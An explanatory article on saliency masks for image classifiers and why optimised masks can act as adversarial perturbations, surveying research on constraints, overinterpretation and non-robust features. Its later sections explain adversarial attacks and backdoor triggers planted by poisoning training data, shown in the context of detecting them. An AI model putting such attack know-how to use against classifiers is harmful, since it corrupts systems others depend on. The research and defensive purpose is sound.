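# Saliency masks that act as adversarial perturbations, and what limits on size, sharpness and clustering can prevent

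## Saliency masks and adversarial perturbations

A saliency mask is a grid of numbers that marks which parts of an input, usually an image, explain the output of a machine-learning classifier. Many methods find the mask by optimisation. A program hides part of the image, measures how the output changes, and adjusts the hidden part until a small edit has a large effect. But classifiers also respond strongly to small edits that mean nothing to a person, called adversarial perturbations, and the search can end on one. The mask then changes the output without showing what the classifier relied on in the original image. The usual remedy is to require masks to be small, sharp-edged and clustered, on the reasoning that an adversarial pattern will seldom have all three properties.

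### What people want a mask for

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. ImageNet, the standard photograph collection for this research, has 1,000 categories. A typical ImageNet network takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 input numbers. It outputs 1,000 scores between 0 and 1, one per category. The network's last step, the softmax, rescales the raw scores to add up to 1, and people read the results as probabilities. The score of class $c$ on image $x$ is written $f_c(x)$. If $f_c(x)$ is 0.93 for "polar bear", the classifier answers "polar bear", but the other 999 scores don't show why.

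Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, use polar bears to show why it matters that a classifier gives no reason for its decision. If polar bears were the only class whose photographs contained snow, a classifier could score 100% on them by detecting snow and ignoring the bear, and testing it on more photographs of the same kind would never reveal this. One way to find out is to collect pictures of snow without bears and of bears without snow. Another, which needs only the original picture, is to mask the bear, leave the snow visible, and check whether the polar bear score stays high.

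Researchers have found real cases of this. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, computed a mask for a picture classified as "chocolate sauce", and the mask highlighted a spoon. When they covered objects by hand, covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar of sauce. ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures apparently contain more spoons than jars. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, report that some systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays depended on the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, even though the disease is in the lungs.

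Medicine provides a second motive. Radiologists routinely support a finding by pointing to a region of the scan and describing it, as Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) observe in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*. A neural network offers nothing comparable, so a mask is meant to point out the region instead.

### The masking operation

A mask $m$ holds one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and a value of 0 replaces it with the corresponding pixel of a second image $a$, the fill, which may be a flat colour, noise, a blurred copy of the original, another picture or content that a separate network paints in. Values in between blend the two:

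$$x' = m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot a,$$

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel and $x'$ is the masked image that goes into the classifier.

For example, suppose a grey pixel has brightness 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the fill has brightness 120. With $m=1$ the pixel stays at 200, and with $m=0$ it becomes 120. With $m=0.25$ it becomes $0.25 \times 200 + 0.75 \times 120 = 140$. With $m=0.98$ it becomes 198.4, a change too small to notice. In a colour picture, the same mask value applies to all three colour channels.

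Each pixel can therefore move only along the line between its original value and the fill. But the plain version of the method gives every pixel its own mask value, which still leaves 50,176 values to adjust in a 224 by 224 picture.

### Deletion and preservation

A deletion mask hides as little as possible while making the class score fall. Dabkowski and Gal call the region it hides the smallest destroying region. A preservation mask keeps as little as possible while the class score stays high, and they call the region it keeps the smallest sufficient region.

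Fong and Vedaldi write the deletion problem, before they add any constraint on the mask's shape, as

$$\min_m \;\; \lambda \sum_u (1-m_u) \; + \; f_c(x'),$$

where $u$ runs over the pixels. The sum is the area penalty. It counts how much of the image the mask hides, and a half-hidden pixel counts as half. The second term is the class score of the masked image. The number $\lambda$, which the researcher picks, sets how much score a hidden pixel has to be worth.

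In an invented example, $\lambda$ is 0.0001 and the untouched picture scores 0.93, so a mask that hides nothing has a total of 0.93. A mask that hides a tenth of the picture, about 5,018 pixels, adds a penalty of 0.50. If it brings the score down to 0.03, the total is 0.53. A mask that hides only a fiftieth adds 0.10, and if the score falls to 0.10, the total is 0.20. The smaller mask is the better solution because its total is lower, even though it leaves the score a little higher.

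For preservation the signs change over:

$$\min_m \;\; \lambda \sum_u m_u \; - \; f_c(x').$$

Now the penalty falls on what the mask keeps, and a high score lowers the total.

The sufficient and destroying regions of a picture can be very different. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of seals in which the sufficient region is tiny. It covers part of one seal's face and some whiskers, and from that region alone the classifier is over 90% confident of "seal". The destroying region is much larger, because leaving one seal visible may be enough to keep the score high. Dabkowski and Gal concede that a person would have trouble recognising anything in the sufficient region, which is a problem if the mask is meant to explain the classifier to people. They would like a region that does well on both tests, and their objective combines the two.

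There are too many possible masks to try them all. Even if each pixel could only be fully kept or fully replaced, there would be $2^{50{,}176}$ of them. The standard method is therefore gradient descent. The program starts from an initial mask and calculates, for every mask value at once, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the objective. It then shifts all the values slightly in the directions that reduce it, and repeats. Fong and Vedaldi run 300 rounds of this for each picture. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a second network, on 250,000 ImageNet pictures, to produce a mask in a single pass. That training also uses gradient descent on an objective of this type, but it is done only once, and the finished network handles more than a hundred pictures per second.

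A gradient heat map takes only one gradient calculation. It shows, for each pixel of the unaltered image, how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Optimising a mask takes hundreds of actual edits to the image, and anyone can test the final mask by applying it to the image and checking the classifier's output.

Mask optimisation is also used on models newer than the classifiers of 2017. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) apply the same blending formula to models that answer questions about a picture in free text. These models have no single class score, so they add up the log-probabilities of the words in the answer that depend most on the image. A single mask has to pass both tests, so hiding the marked region should make those words unlikely, and showing only that region should make them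 likely again.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to alter a classifier's output without changing the label a person would give. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the familiar example. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then added a faint pattern that looks like coloured noise and moves each value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The result still looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

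Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a class's raw score were a weighted sum of the inputs, and no input could move by more than $\varepsilon$. The score would rise most if every input moved by $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $w$, the score would rise by $\varepsilon w n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.007$, 150,528 inputs and weights of average size, say, 0.01, the rise is about 10.5. After the softmax, that multiplies the odds of the class by tens of thousands.

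Real networks are not weighted sums, and researchers still dispute how much of the phenomenon this account covers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric account, based on the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard ImageNet network, that set extends in over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of a class vary in roughly 20. If that is right, almost any picture is close to images that the network would confidently put in almost any class, and hardly any of those images would look like that class to a person.

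Adversarial perturbations remain an open problem. Salvatore and colleagues report a network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary small test pictures correctly, but 0% under attack. Training on attacked images helps but has drawbacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four classifiers trained this way. The best classifies 79.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and 62.3% when an attack may shift each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke.

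Technical papers usually replace the person's judgement in the definition with a limit on the size of the change. In the version that Salvatore and colleagues use, an attack is a change $\delta$, no larger than a fixed $\varepsilon$, such that the top-scoring class of $x+\delta$ is wrong. The limit is convenient to compute, but for masks the person's judgement is the better test, because a mask may visibly blot out a patch of sky and still leave the label obvious to a person.

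### Where the two searches meet

The deletion objective has nearly the same form as an attack on a classifier. Both search for a small change that lowers the score of the current class, and both can use the classifier's gradient to find it. A mask has less freedom, since it can only move pixels towards the fill. But no term in the deletion objective depends on why the score fell. The mask may have hidden the bear, or it may have created an artefact, a feature absent from the original image to which the classifier responds. An adversarial mask is one that works through the pattern it imposes rather than the content it hides or keeps. Both of the 2017 teams found such masks in their experiments.

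Masks are therefore constrained to be small, sharp and clustered. A small mask selects only a little of the image. A sharp mask has values close to 0 or 1, so it either keeps or replaces each pixel, and those values change abruptly at the edge of the selected region. A clustered mask selects pixels that form a few connected regions. Many methods encourage clustering with a penalty called total variation.

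Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, combine versions of the limits on size, sharpness and clustering in one definition. They define the explanation of a diagnosis as the smallest compact and connected region, with each pixel either in or out, whose replacement by healthy tissue brings the disease score down to a set threshold. They also require a map to be informative, narrowing the image down to regions that make sense to a clinician, and faithful to the classifier. The three limits act on the shape of the mask, so it is easy to see how they make a map more readable. It is much less obvious whether they also make it more faithful by separating evidence from artefacts.

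## How the search for a mask arrives at an adversarial perturbation

The argument for expecting adversarial masks has four premises. First, every mask is a perturbation of the image. Second, many small, coordinated changes can move a classifier's score a long way. Third, the optimisation favours the mask that lowers the score most relative to its penalty. Fourth, there are far more scattered masks than clustered ones. If all four hold, a search with no limit on the mask's shape will tend to end on a scattered pattern that has little to do with the object in the picture.

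### Every mask is a perturbation

Subtracting the original image from the masked image gives the change that the mask makes:

$$x' - x = (1-m)\cdot(a-x).$$

This is the $\delta$ of an adversarial attack in another notation.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a summary of several years of work by Fuxin Li's group at Oregon State University, notes that mask optimisation closely resembles an adversarial attack. Counterfactual explanations, which alter a picture until the classifier changes its answer, resemble attacks in the same way. According to *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), the main difference is that an attack on an undefended classifier often produces imperceptible noise rather than a meaningful change.

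### Small changes add up

In the weighted sum that Goodfellow and his colleagues used, the effect of a small step of fixed size grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the average weight stays the same. Networks with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, so the growth is slower. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures, the effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as one of 32 by 32, which makes the network about seven times as sensitive to the worst possible step of a given size. The proof applies to networks before training, so it explains their initial vulnerability but not how much of it remains after training.

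Depth adds to the effect. A deep network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with nonlinear steps in between. Elliott (2021) points out in *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* that where those steps act almost linearly, the amplification of a well-chosen change can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If each of 19 layers enlarged a change by half, it would end up about 2,200 times as large. A random change will seldom be amplified in this way, but the optimiser can use the gradient to find one that is.

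### The optimiser takes the cheapest route

Suppose that the class score responds linearly to the mask, and let $e_u$ be the change in the score when the fill completely replaces pixel $u$. The deletion objective then becomes

$$f_c(x) + \sum_u (1-m_u)(\lambda + e_u).$$

The optimiser can treat each pixel separately. If replacing a pixel lowers the score by more than $\lambda$, the bracket is negative and it is best to hide the pixel; otherwise it is best to keep it. This does not depend on whether the pixel belongs to the bear or the snow, or on whether the mask also hides its neighbours. In a real network the effects of different pixels interact, so gradient descent has to recalculate them at every step, but each step follows the same rule.

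Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can only reach an adversarial mask if there is a downhill route to one. In *Ablation Path Saliency*, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) suggest, based on how their own searches behaved, that there usually is a route because the set of images a classifier assigns to a class has thin folds that extend close to ordinary photographs. A search can follow a fold step by step, but it would probably miss a small, isolated region.

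They optimised pairs of mask sequences that gradually replaced a photograph with a blurred copy. One sequence had to keep the class for as long as possible and the other had to lose it as soon as possible, while the two stayed similar. On 100 photographs of everyday scenes, with little smoothing of the masks, the results included a separate group with scores so high that they suggested the masks were adversarial. That group disappeared when the smoothing filter reached a width of 5 pixels, and the masks then pointed to the right object more often.

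A deletion objective uses only the size of a score change, which can't show what caused the change. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) tested 72 image classifiers on pairs of pictures with the same object and different backgrounds, gradually revealing both pictures in each pair. A difference in score between the partly revealed pictures could agree with the final difference between the complete pictures, oppose it, or appear even though the complete pictures scored about the same. Among cases where the differences were nearly equal in size, judgements based on size alone matched the classifier's independently measured behaviour 35.0% of the time, which is close to guessing among three options. Splitting the difference into these three parts raised the figure to 96.4%. The third part can also come from uncertainty near a decision boundary, so it isn't a direct measure of artefacts.

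### Scattered masks outnumber clustered ones

A simple linear example shows how much difference the choice of pixels can make. In this example, replacing any pixel of a 224 by 224 picture changes the class score by +1 or −1, at random and independently of the other pixels. No region matters more than any other, so no region is the right one to mask. The mask hides exactly 1,000 pixels, about 2% of the picture.

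If the search can choose any pixels, it picks 1,000 of the roughly 25,000 that lower the score when hidden, for a total change of −1,000. A 25-by-40 block in a fixed position also hides 1,000 pixels, but about half of them raise the score and half lower it, so the block typically raises or lowers the score by only about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$.

The search could also try the block in every position and keep the best one. There are at most 50,176 positions, one for each pixel where the block's corner might lie. For $N$ random totals of typical size $\sigma$, the largest is on average no more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which here is

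$$31.6 \times \sqrt{2 \ln 50{,}176} \approx 147.$$

So the scattered mask moves the score almost seven times as far as the best block, because there are far more scattered masks to choose from. There are about 50,000 possible blocks, but the number of ways to choose 1,000 pixels out of 50,176 has more than 2,100 digits.

An object added to the picture fills one block of 25 by 40 pixels. Replacing 600 of those pixels with the fill lowers the score and replacing the other 400 raises it, so hiding the whole object changes the score by −200. A search restricted to blocks will normally find the object, because the best of the random blocks reaches only about −147. An unrestricted search can still reach −1,000 without changing any of the object's pixels. If the object were less distinctive, with 550 pixels that lower the score and 450 that raise it, hiding it would change the score by only −100,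 and even the search restricted to blocks could miss it.

The assumption of independence makes clustering look more effective than it is. Real networks respond to edges, textures and shapes, so the effect of replacing a pixel depends heavily on its neighbours. Suppose instead that the pixels come in 5 by 5 patches, and all 25 pixels in a patch have the same effect. A block of 1,000 pixels then covers about 40 patches, its typical total rises from 32 to 158, and the limit for the best block rises from 147 to about 736. Choosing pixels freely still gives −1,000, so most of the gap has closed. The example also leaves out combinations of pixels, such as two replaced pixels that do nothing separately but create an edge together, and a compact region can contain many such patterns.

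### Recorded cases

Fong and Vedaldi give two examples in which the search went wrong, both from photographs that GoogLeNet had classified correctly with high confidence. The first photograph shows a cup. They searched for a mask that would lower the scores of the five leading classes, using flat colour, noise and blur together as fills. The resulting mask added finely structured swirls along the rim of the cup, and GoogLeNet no longer classified the picture correctly.

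The other photograph shows a pole against the sky, which Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues identify as a maypole. This time the fill was a flat colour. The mask made sharp-edged marks in the sky beside the pole and left the pole uncovered, although a person would expect it to cover the pole. GoogLeNet again failed to recognise the picture. The settings that Fong and Vedaldi list for this mask include a penalty on scattered masks, with the same weight as in their standard method, but apparently that penalty was not enough by itself to prevent the marks. Their standard method also uses a blurred fill. A blurred copy of a smooth sky is almost identical to the original, so the mask could have changed little there.

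Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat". Their mask changes the photograph so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference, but the classifier no longer gives it that label. The mask hides almost nothing, so missing content can't explain the change.

The pole and the cat are the clearest cases because the object is still there in both pictures. The cup is more ambiguous because the swirls lie on the cup itself and damage its outline, which the classifier may really use. All three examples were chosen as illustrations, and neither paper reports how often such masks occur, though Fong and Vedaldi write that the unconstrained objective is strongly attracted to them.

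Dabkowski and Gal connect the problem with optimising a mask for one picture at a time, because more than a hundred rounds of adjustment can fit the mask to that picture's peculiarities. This was one of their reasons for training a second network to produce the masks. A network that has to handle many thousands of pictures can't easily tailor a pattern to each one, although they concede that it could in theory still learn to produce adversarial masks.

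### Why high resolution makes it worse

Many methods optimise a coarse grid of mask values and enlarge it to the size of the picture, rather than optimising one value per pixel. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 values and a 28 by 28 grid has 784, compared with 50,176 at full resolution. By the counting argument, adversarial masks should become easier to find as the grid gets finer. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports this, and calls adversarial masks one of the main barriers to high-resolution masks in earlier work.

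In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), from the same group, measured masks in two ways on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For the deletion score, they blurred the mask's highest-ranked pixels a few at a time and averaged the class score along the way, so lower is better. For the insertion score, they started from a blurred picture and restored the pixels in the same order, so higher is better. An adversarial mask should do well on deletion and badly on insertion, because blurring the pixels it marks is enough to disturb the classifier, but restoring them doesn't reveal the object.

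Removing the penalty on scattered masks slightly improved the deletion score at full resolution, from 0.034 to 0.031, but lowered the insertion score from 0.52 to 0.37. At 28 by 28, the insertion score fell only from 0.57 to 0.52. The unpenalised masks would have looked better at both resolutions if judged by the deletion score alone.

Even with the penalty, their method sometimes produced adversarial masks. *iGOS++*, by Khorram, Lawson and Li, gives an example in which a network given only the 6% of pixels that method ranked highest had 1.4% confidence in the correct class. *iGOS++* changed the objective to reward insertion as well as deletion, and the network's confidence was 99.2% when it was given the top 6% of pixels from the new mask.

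However, a low insertion score is not conclusive, because a classifier may need part of an object without being able to recognise the object from that part alone. Scattered fragments of a real object may also be unrecognisable simply because they are fragments.

### Whether a mask is strong enough

The four premises don't determine how strong an attack a mask can be. An attacker can make any pixel brighter or darker, while a mask can only move it towards the fill. In the linear example, an attacker could give every pixel an effect of −1, but a mask has to leave unchanged the half of the pixels that would raise the score if moved towards the fill.

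Colour weakens the mask further, because one mask value moves the red, green and blue values together. Suppose the three movements are the same size and each is equally likely to help or hurt. Of the eight combinations, one has a net benefit of 3, three have a net benefit of 1, and in the other four it is best to leave the pixel unchanged. The average benefit is $(3 + 3 \times 1)/8 = 0.75$ per pixel, a quarter of the 3 that an attacker always gets by setting each colour separately with the same step size.

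In the weighted sum from the panda example, that would reduce the change in the raw score from 10.5 to about 2.6. But an ordinary mask has no limit on its step size. If the fill differs from the picture by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a mask value of 0.9 moves a pixel by 0.03. That is about four times the step in the panda picture, enough to offset the whole reduction.

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether a mask could make a network assign a photograph to the class it considered least likely. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The search for each mask started from a plain grey image and could only restore parts of the photograph. It succeeded for every photograph on all four networks tested. From a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, it produced an image that the network classified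 as "limousine" with a probability of 1.

Restricting each pixel to values between the photograph and the fill therefore does little to prevent an attack. The masks in this test had more freedom than most, though, because each pixel had a separate mask value for each colour and the researchers switched off the area penalty. The 100% is an upper limit for ordinary masks, not an estimate of how often they fail.

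Wagner and colleagues then repeated the test with a filter on the gradient. The filter blocked changes that would activate a unit inside the network more strongly than the original photograph did, or activate a unit that the photograph had left inactive. The success rate dropped to 0.2% on one network and to zero on the other three. This is good evidence that the earlier masks worked by creating features that were absent from the photograph.

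### A scattered mask may still be right

Scatter doesn't prove that a mask is adversarial, though the counting argument makes it suspicious. Wagner and colleagues used their filter without any smoothing to compute a deletion mask for a fence. The mask was as thin and broken up as the fence, and consisted mainly of fence pixels.

Qi and colleagues give a harder case, a photograph of a daddy longlegs, which has very long, thin legs. When they added random noise to the image during the search, the full-resolution mask covered the entire legs. Without the noise, the mask did worse on insertion, and they suspect that it only broke each leg, which may be enough to lower the classifier's score. Both masks are thin and lie on the animal, so a penalty that measured only how scattered they were would barely separate them.

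However, scatter does seem to accompany artefacts. Elliott penalised perturbations for the changes they caused in a network's internal layers. In a representative example, the perturbation became more compact and moved onto the object as the penalty covered more of the higher layers. Connectedness is weaker evidence that a mask is correct, since the swirls on the cup run along its rim and are still wrong.

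### How size and clustering pull in opposite directions

In the linear example, a stricter limit on size makes a mask less trustworthy. Suppose one mask hides the object's 1,000 pixels and changes the score by −200, while a scattered mask hides 1,000 other pixels and changes it by −1,000. At $\lambda = 0.05$, each mask has an area penalty of 50, so both lower the score by more than their penalty. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is 500, and only the scattered mask still does. A heavier area penalty rules out the object mask first because hiding a pixel of the object lowers the score less, on average, than hiding a hand-picked pixel from elsewhere.

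Wagner and colleagues saw something similar in the agama picture. When they searched for a mask that preserved the correct class, the search without the gradient filter kept far fewer pixels than the search with it. They attribute this to extra structures created by the unfiltered search, which allowed the mask to preserve the class with less of the lizard.

A penalty on scatter has the opposite effect. Suppose that the objective adds 0.25 for every pair of neighbouring pixels where one is hidden and the other is not, and that $\lambda$ is 0.05. A block of 25 by 40 pixels has 130 such pairs along its edge, so hiding the object adds penalties of 50 for area and 32.5 for edges, a total of 82.5, which is less than the gain of 200. A thousand isolated pixels have four such pairs each, so their penalties are 50 for area and 1,000 for edges. The total of 1,050 exceeds the gain of 1,000, so the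 scattered mask is now worse than no mask.

However, two neighbouring pixels that each lower the score by 1 have six such pairs between them, so they incur a penalty of 1.6 for a gain of 2. At this weight, the optimiser could therefore replace isolated pixels with small clumps, and only a heavier penalty would stop it. Sagemüller and Verdier had the same difficulty with real images. Strong enough smoothing largely prevented adversarial masks, but they could not tell in advance how much was enough.

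## What separates evidence from an artefact

Researchers need a standard for distinguishing artefacts from real evidence to tell which a constraint has removed. The literature on masks has at least three, and they classify many scattered masks differently.

### Three standards

By the human standard, a region is evidence if a person would accept it as a reason for the label. The complaint about the maypole mask is based on this standard.

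Fong and Vedaldi use a different standard, based on the network's normal use. They treat an explanation as a rule that predicts the classifier's output over some range of images, and they measure its faithfulness by the rule's average error over that range. They call artefacts informative because artefacts explain part of what a network does. But they want to describe how the network behaves in normal operation, when it would almost never receive the images that trigger artefacts. They accept that some artefacts look natural, so they don't use strange appearance as the criterion.

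Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, count whatever the classifier responds to as evidence. They allow only tests that use the network and its dataset, without human judgement or newly trained networks. Within those limits, they write, "artifacts" has no interpretation, because a pattern that looks like an artefact to a person may matter to the network. But a mask can also keep the score high because the positions of its grey pixels carry a signal, so they also require soundness, which means that the same method must fail to justify labels that the classifier rejects.

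*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) includes a mask that counts as evidence under some of the three standards but not others. It keeps a sparse set of pixels from a photograph of a traffic light and replaces the rest with a flat colour. The kept pixels are in the sky, but Inception v3, an ImageNet network, still classifies the image as "traffic light" with at least 90% confidence.

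This mask is wrong by the human standard. It is unclear whether it is wrong by the standard of normal use, because the network does not normally receive pictures that are almost entirely blank, and its score on one doesn't show whether the sky matters when the traffic light is visible. The sky may well matter, since people often photograph traffic lights from below. The sky pixels count as evidence by the response standard, provided that the same search can't find a mask that supports a wrong label equally well.

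The spoon in the chocolate sauce photograph fails the human standard but passes the other two. The marks in the sky beside the maypole pass only the response standard. The human standard also depends on what people are asked. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical paper from 2020, cites experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, their guesses were well above chance, although they would not have chosen those labels themselves.

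### Tiny subsets that keep the score high

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. They looked for it mainly in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

Their search starts from the complete picture and tries hiding each pixel separately, replacing it with the dataset's average colour. It permanently hides the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least, and repeats this until no pixels are left. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches 99%. An ImageNet picture would need about 4 billion runs of the network, so for ImageNet they used the gradient to choose 100 pixels at a time.

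On CIFAR-10, the resulting subsets contained on average 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, depending on the network, or about 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels. When Carter and colleagues kept the last 5% of pixels instead, the ResNet18 network classified 94.8% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for complete pictures, and its average confidence rose slightly. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was about 10%, which is chance. Four people who looked at 100 of the selected subsets classified 19.2% of them correctly.

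The search alone might explain these results, because it has so many subsets to choose from that it may find ones that a particular network happens to score highly. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks from random starting weights, using only the 5% subsets of the training pictures. These networks reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on the 5% subsets of the test pictures, compared with 50% to 54% for networks trained and tested on random pixels.

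This suggests a real statistical signal, because an accident of one network's weights should not help a new network trained from scratch. The new networks had to learn something from the training subsets that also held for unseen pictures. The kept pixels also have their original colours, whereas an adversarial attack alters them.

The result is weaker on ImageNet. Inception v3 scored 71.4% when trained and tested on a selected tenth of the pixels and 64.5% on a random tenth, so most of what it learned was available from almost any tenth of the picture.

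### The answer can leak through the mask

Another weakness of the retraining test is that the first network's choice of pixels may reveal its answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a task in which a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A mask that hides the object leaves a hole on the same side, so a new network can learn to answer correctly from the hole.

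They measured this leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone, without the pictures' colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete pictures in their set-up. Those masks came from gradient heat maps, so the figure doesn't directly apply to Carter and colleagues' subsets.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) analyses methods that train one network to select features of an input and another to predict the label from them. If the full input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector can in principle leak the label completely by revealing a single feature. With ten classes, it could reveal pixel 1 for an aeroplane, pixel 2 for a car and so on, and the second network could identify the class from the pixel's position, whatever its colour.

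Carter and colleagues' figures suggest that something similar happened in their experiment. ResNet20, a much smaller network than ResNet18, scored 92.5% on complete pictures but 94.9% when they trained and tested it on the 5% subsets selected with ResNet18. That is almost exactly ResNet18's own score on those subsets. The simplest explanation is that the selection passed on ResNet18's answers, through the positions of the pixels, their colours or both. Training a network on the positions alone would show how much of the signal they carry.

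Two further results limit what the subsets show about ordinary pictures. Networks that Carter and colleagues trained on complete pictures scored only 26% to 29% on ResNet18's subsets. This is above chance, so the subsets contain some shared signal, but most of it was specific to ResNet18. Networks trained only on subsets scored between 21% and 42% on complete pictures. Carter and colleagues point out that complete pictures are very unlike the subsets these networks learned from, so a low score is hard to interpret.

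The retraining test therefore shows that the selected subsets contain a pattern other networks can learn, but not how much of that pattern was in the pictures before ResNet18 selected from them.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, avoided this problem by testing on ordinary, complete photographs. They define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

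$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if the agreement survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_\delta\, y\,g(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust. It helps classify ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in photographs. They chose a new label for each CIFAR-10 training picture, added a faint perturbation that made a trained network give the picture that label, and stored the perturbed picture under the new label. To a person, the stored pictures look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The team then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on the original test pictures with the correct labels.

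With randomly chosen labels, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In another version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so all dogs might be relabelled as frogs. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call dogs frogs on the test. The new network still scored 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. It must have learned from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

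One objection is that the new network only copied the old one. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, part of a published discussion of the paper, Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It could still be copying the features that the first network uses, but that is what they hypothesize.

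Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied with a method for constructing adversarial examples that arise from flaws in one classifier, not from properties of the data. A network trained on those examples does not learn to classify ordinary pictures well. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that some adversarial examples exploit real patterns.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the mixture in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. They then compared the copies' average output on a picture before and after the attack, and divided the difference by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A result near 1 means the attack changed something the copies also use, while a result near 0 means it exploited a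 flaw in one network, which they call a bug.

On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the weakest attacks exploited bugs in the classifier, while most of the stronger ones used patterns from the data. A mask can change pixels by much more than these attacks did, so if the finding holds for masks too, many adversarial masks exploit patterns that help to classify photographs.

A pattern that is predictive across the dataset can still be an artefact of the mask. A deletion mask may hide a faint texture that the network uses to recognise a cat, or it may add a faint texture that the network associates with dogs. Both textures may be predictive, but only the cat texture was in the original picture. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment shows that networks can use invisible patterns, but it can't show whether a particular mask has removed or created one.

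Ilyas and colleagues argue that forcing explanations to look meaningful can hide features that the model uses, which complicates the case for constraining masks. Carter and colleagues likewise argue that if a classifier relies on nonsensical pixels, a faithful mask should show them, and that a tidier mask may lead users to believe the classifier works as intended.

### Backdoors, where the cause is known

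In most photographs nobody knows for certain what the classifier relied on, but backdoor attacks are an exception. An attacker adds a pattern, the trigger, to a small share of the training pictures and gives them all a chosen label. The trained network classifies ordinary pictures normally, but outputs the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. The trigger causes that output even though it can be something meaningless to a person, such as a small black-and-white square in a corner.

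Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, tested whether a mask could find such triggers. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, computes a preservation mask by minimising

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_1 + \alpha\sum_u m_u + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(m).$$

The first term keeps the network's whole output close to its output on the original picture. The other two penalise area and total variation, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The fill is a random colour that changes at every step, so the search can't adapt to one fill.

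The attacks added triggers to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Three used small patches or scattered pixels as triggers, and the masks revealed them. For a clean picture, the mask was large and covered the main object. Eight other attacks spread the trigger over the entire picture, but the masks for those pictures were still small, scattered and away from the object.

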